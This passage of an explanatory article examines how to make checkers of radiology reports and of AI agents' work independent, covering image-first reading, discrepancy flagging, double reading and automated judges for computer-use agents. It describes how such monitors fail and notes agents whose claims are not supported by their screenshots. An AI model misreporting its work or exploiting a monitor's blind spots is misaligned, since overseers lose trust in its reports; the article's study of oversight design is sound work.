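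share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16 × r

With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12% together, three times as many as they would if they were independent.

Shared text can make two checkers tend to miss the same errors, even when neither sees the other's answer. Suppose one in five errors comes with a false note that supports it. If each checker misses 60% of those errors and 10% of the rest, it misses 20% overall.

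| Errors | Share of all errors | Missed by each checker | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a supporting false note | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Without one | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 8% |

Here the pair misses 8% of errors, twice as many as independent checkers would, and nine in ten of the missed errors come with a false note. A hospital that tested the checkers only on ordinary errors would expect the pair to miss 1%.

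Withholding the text does not make two readers fully independent, because some images are hard for everyone. When Taib's readers worked without AI, they cleared only 21% of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged. Many of those mammograms must have looked suspicious even without the AI's flag.

A person and a model will differ in some of what misleads them. For example, text that only a model can read cannot sway a radiologist, but a second model that receives the same altered scan may repeat the first one's mistake.

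### Looking at the image first

The easiest safeguard is for the checker to look at the image before reading anyone else's opinion. Sorantin and colleagues recommend that radiologists form their own impression before reading earlier reports or computer findings, and read the referring diagnosis only after looking at the images. Pesapane gives the same advice about AI. Radiologists in the MASAI trial read each mammogram before looking at the AI's marks. But the trial changed several things at once, so its results can't show how much the order helped.

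Delaying the clinical history can remove most of its benefit, as it did in Berbaum's 1994 experiment. The argument for delaying an AI draft is stronger, because a draft based only on the image contains no new facts about the patient. The main drawback is the time needed to look again if the draft mentions something the radiologist missed.

A first look at the image alone is more useful to a later checker if the radiologist or model records the answer. If that answer was "clear lungs" and the final answer is "pneumonia", the checker can see that the context changed the answer and assess whether it deserved so much weight.

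A model may record its own answer first and still use it poorly. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question from the image before judging two candidate answers. Its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% when the more informative candidate was the worse one, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% when that candidate was the better one. Overall accuracy dropped slightly because GPT-4o sometimes rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

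The judge did better when it corrected both candidate answers against the image, merged them and used the result as its reference. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, but it still chose correctly only 45.3% of the time when the more informative answer was worse. For another model, the extra step increased the time per judgment from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. The reference is also not independent of the candidate answers, because the judge reads them before writing it.

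Andrade and colleagues had their judge first write down what a good attempt should involve, seeing only the task and the opening screenshot, and then examine what the agent had done in a separate step. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the judge, detection of failures rose from 40% to 65%, while approval of successful attempts fell from 96% to 92%. With GPT-5, detection of failures rose less, from 78% to 87%, and approval of successes barely changed.

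Telling a model to ignore something is less reliable than withholding it. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 models label how a phrase was used in a sentence and told them to disregard the picture beside it. Adding a picture still changed about 20% of the labels, though usually not towards the meaning the picture showed. The irrelevant material in this test was an image, so the result may not apply exactly to irrelevant notes.

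### Flagging disagreements

Another design compares a reading of the image with the written report and sends any conflict to a person. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) built such a checker, described in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*. An image classifier scores each X-ray for nine findings without receiving the report. A small language model then compares those scores with the report and flags disagreements, such as a high score for fluid around the lung when the report says there is none.

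In an earlier version of their test, Cheng and colleagues inserted errors into reports, but a model could score well from the text alone. They therefore paired each of two real reports with each of two sets of scores from other patients. Each report and each set of scores appeared in one matching pair and one conflicting pair, so a checker that used only the report or only the scores could get at most half right. Their checker got 98.5% right, while a program that looked for keywords and negations got 80.5%.

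The 98.5% figure measures how well the checker compares a report with the classifier's scores, not how often it finds a real mistake. If the classifier misreads the X-ray, a correct comparison produces a false flag, or no flag if the radiologist made the same mistake. But the classifier doesn't read the clinical note, so a false note can't affect it, and its errors are more independent of the radiologist's than those of a model that does read the note.

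False flags could take up a lot of time. Conti and colleagues put radiologists' everyday error rate at 3% to 6%. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports contain an error, and a checker catches 80% of those errors but wrongly flags 10% of the error-free reports. It would raise 32 correct flags and 96 false ones. Someone who finds nothing wrong in three out of four flagged reports may soon start dismissing flags without looking properly.

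*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated judge for computer tasks that scores each attempt with and without the screenshots to expose claims the screenshots don't support. It wrongly approved 1% to 8% of failures, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. Scoring each attempt both ways may explain only part of the gain, because the judge also used a newer model and several other improvements. When the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the judge relies on the screenshots. That rule suits screenshots, which directly record what happened on a screen, better than X-rays, which can look clear in a patient with pneumonia.

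A checker can also look for more evidence and decline to decide if it doesn't find enough. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that reduced false approvals from 27.9% to 13.9% on one set of computer tasks and from 15.4% to 7.7% on another. It left 22% and 18% of cases undecided, respectively, and people would have to check those.

### A separate second reader

Many breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, but the second may know what the first decided. In MASAI's comparison group, for example, the second reading was not blinded to the first. A second reader who knows the first decision can still catch mistakes, but is less independent than one who starts with only the image.

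In an experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI as when it came from a person, perhaps because people are readier to overrule software than a colleague. The final decisions were still less accurate with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because the AI flagged more healthy women.

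Using AI as a separate reader can save time, but it creates more disagreements for people to settle. The same paper describes a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI. One radiologist and the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. In another evaluation, human readings fell by 41% and arbitration rose by 11%.

These evaluations concerned mammograms, where most of the evidence is in the image. For scans that are hard to interpret without the patient's history, a second reader who never sees that history would probably disagree with the first more often, in many cases because of the missing context. Whoever settles these disagreements will presumably read the patient's notes, so a false note could still decide the case.
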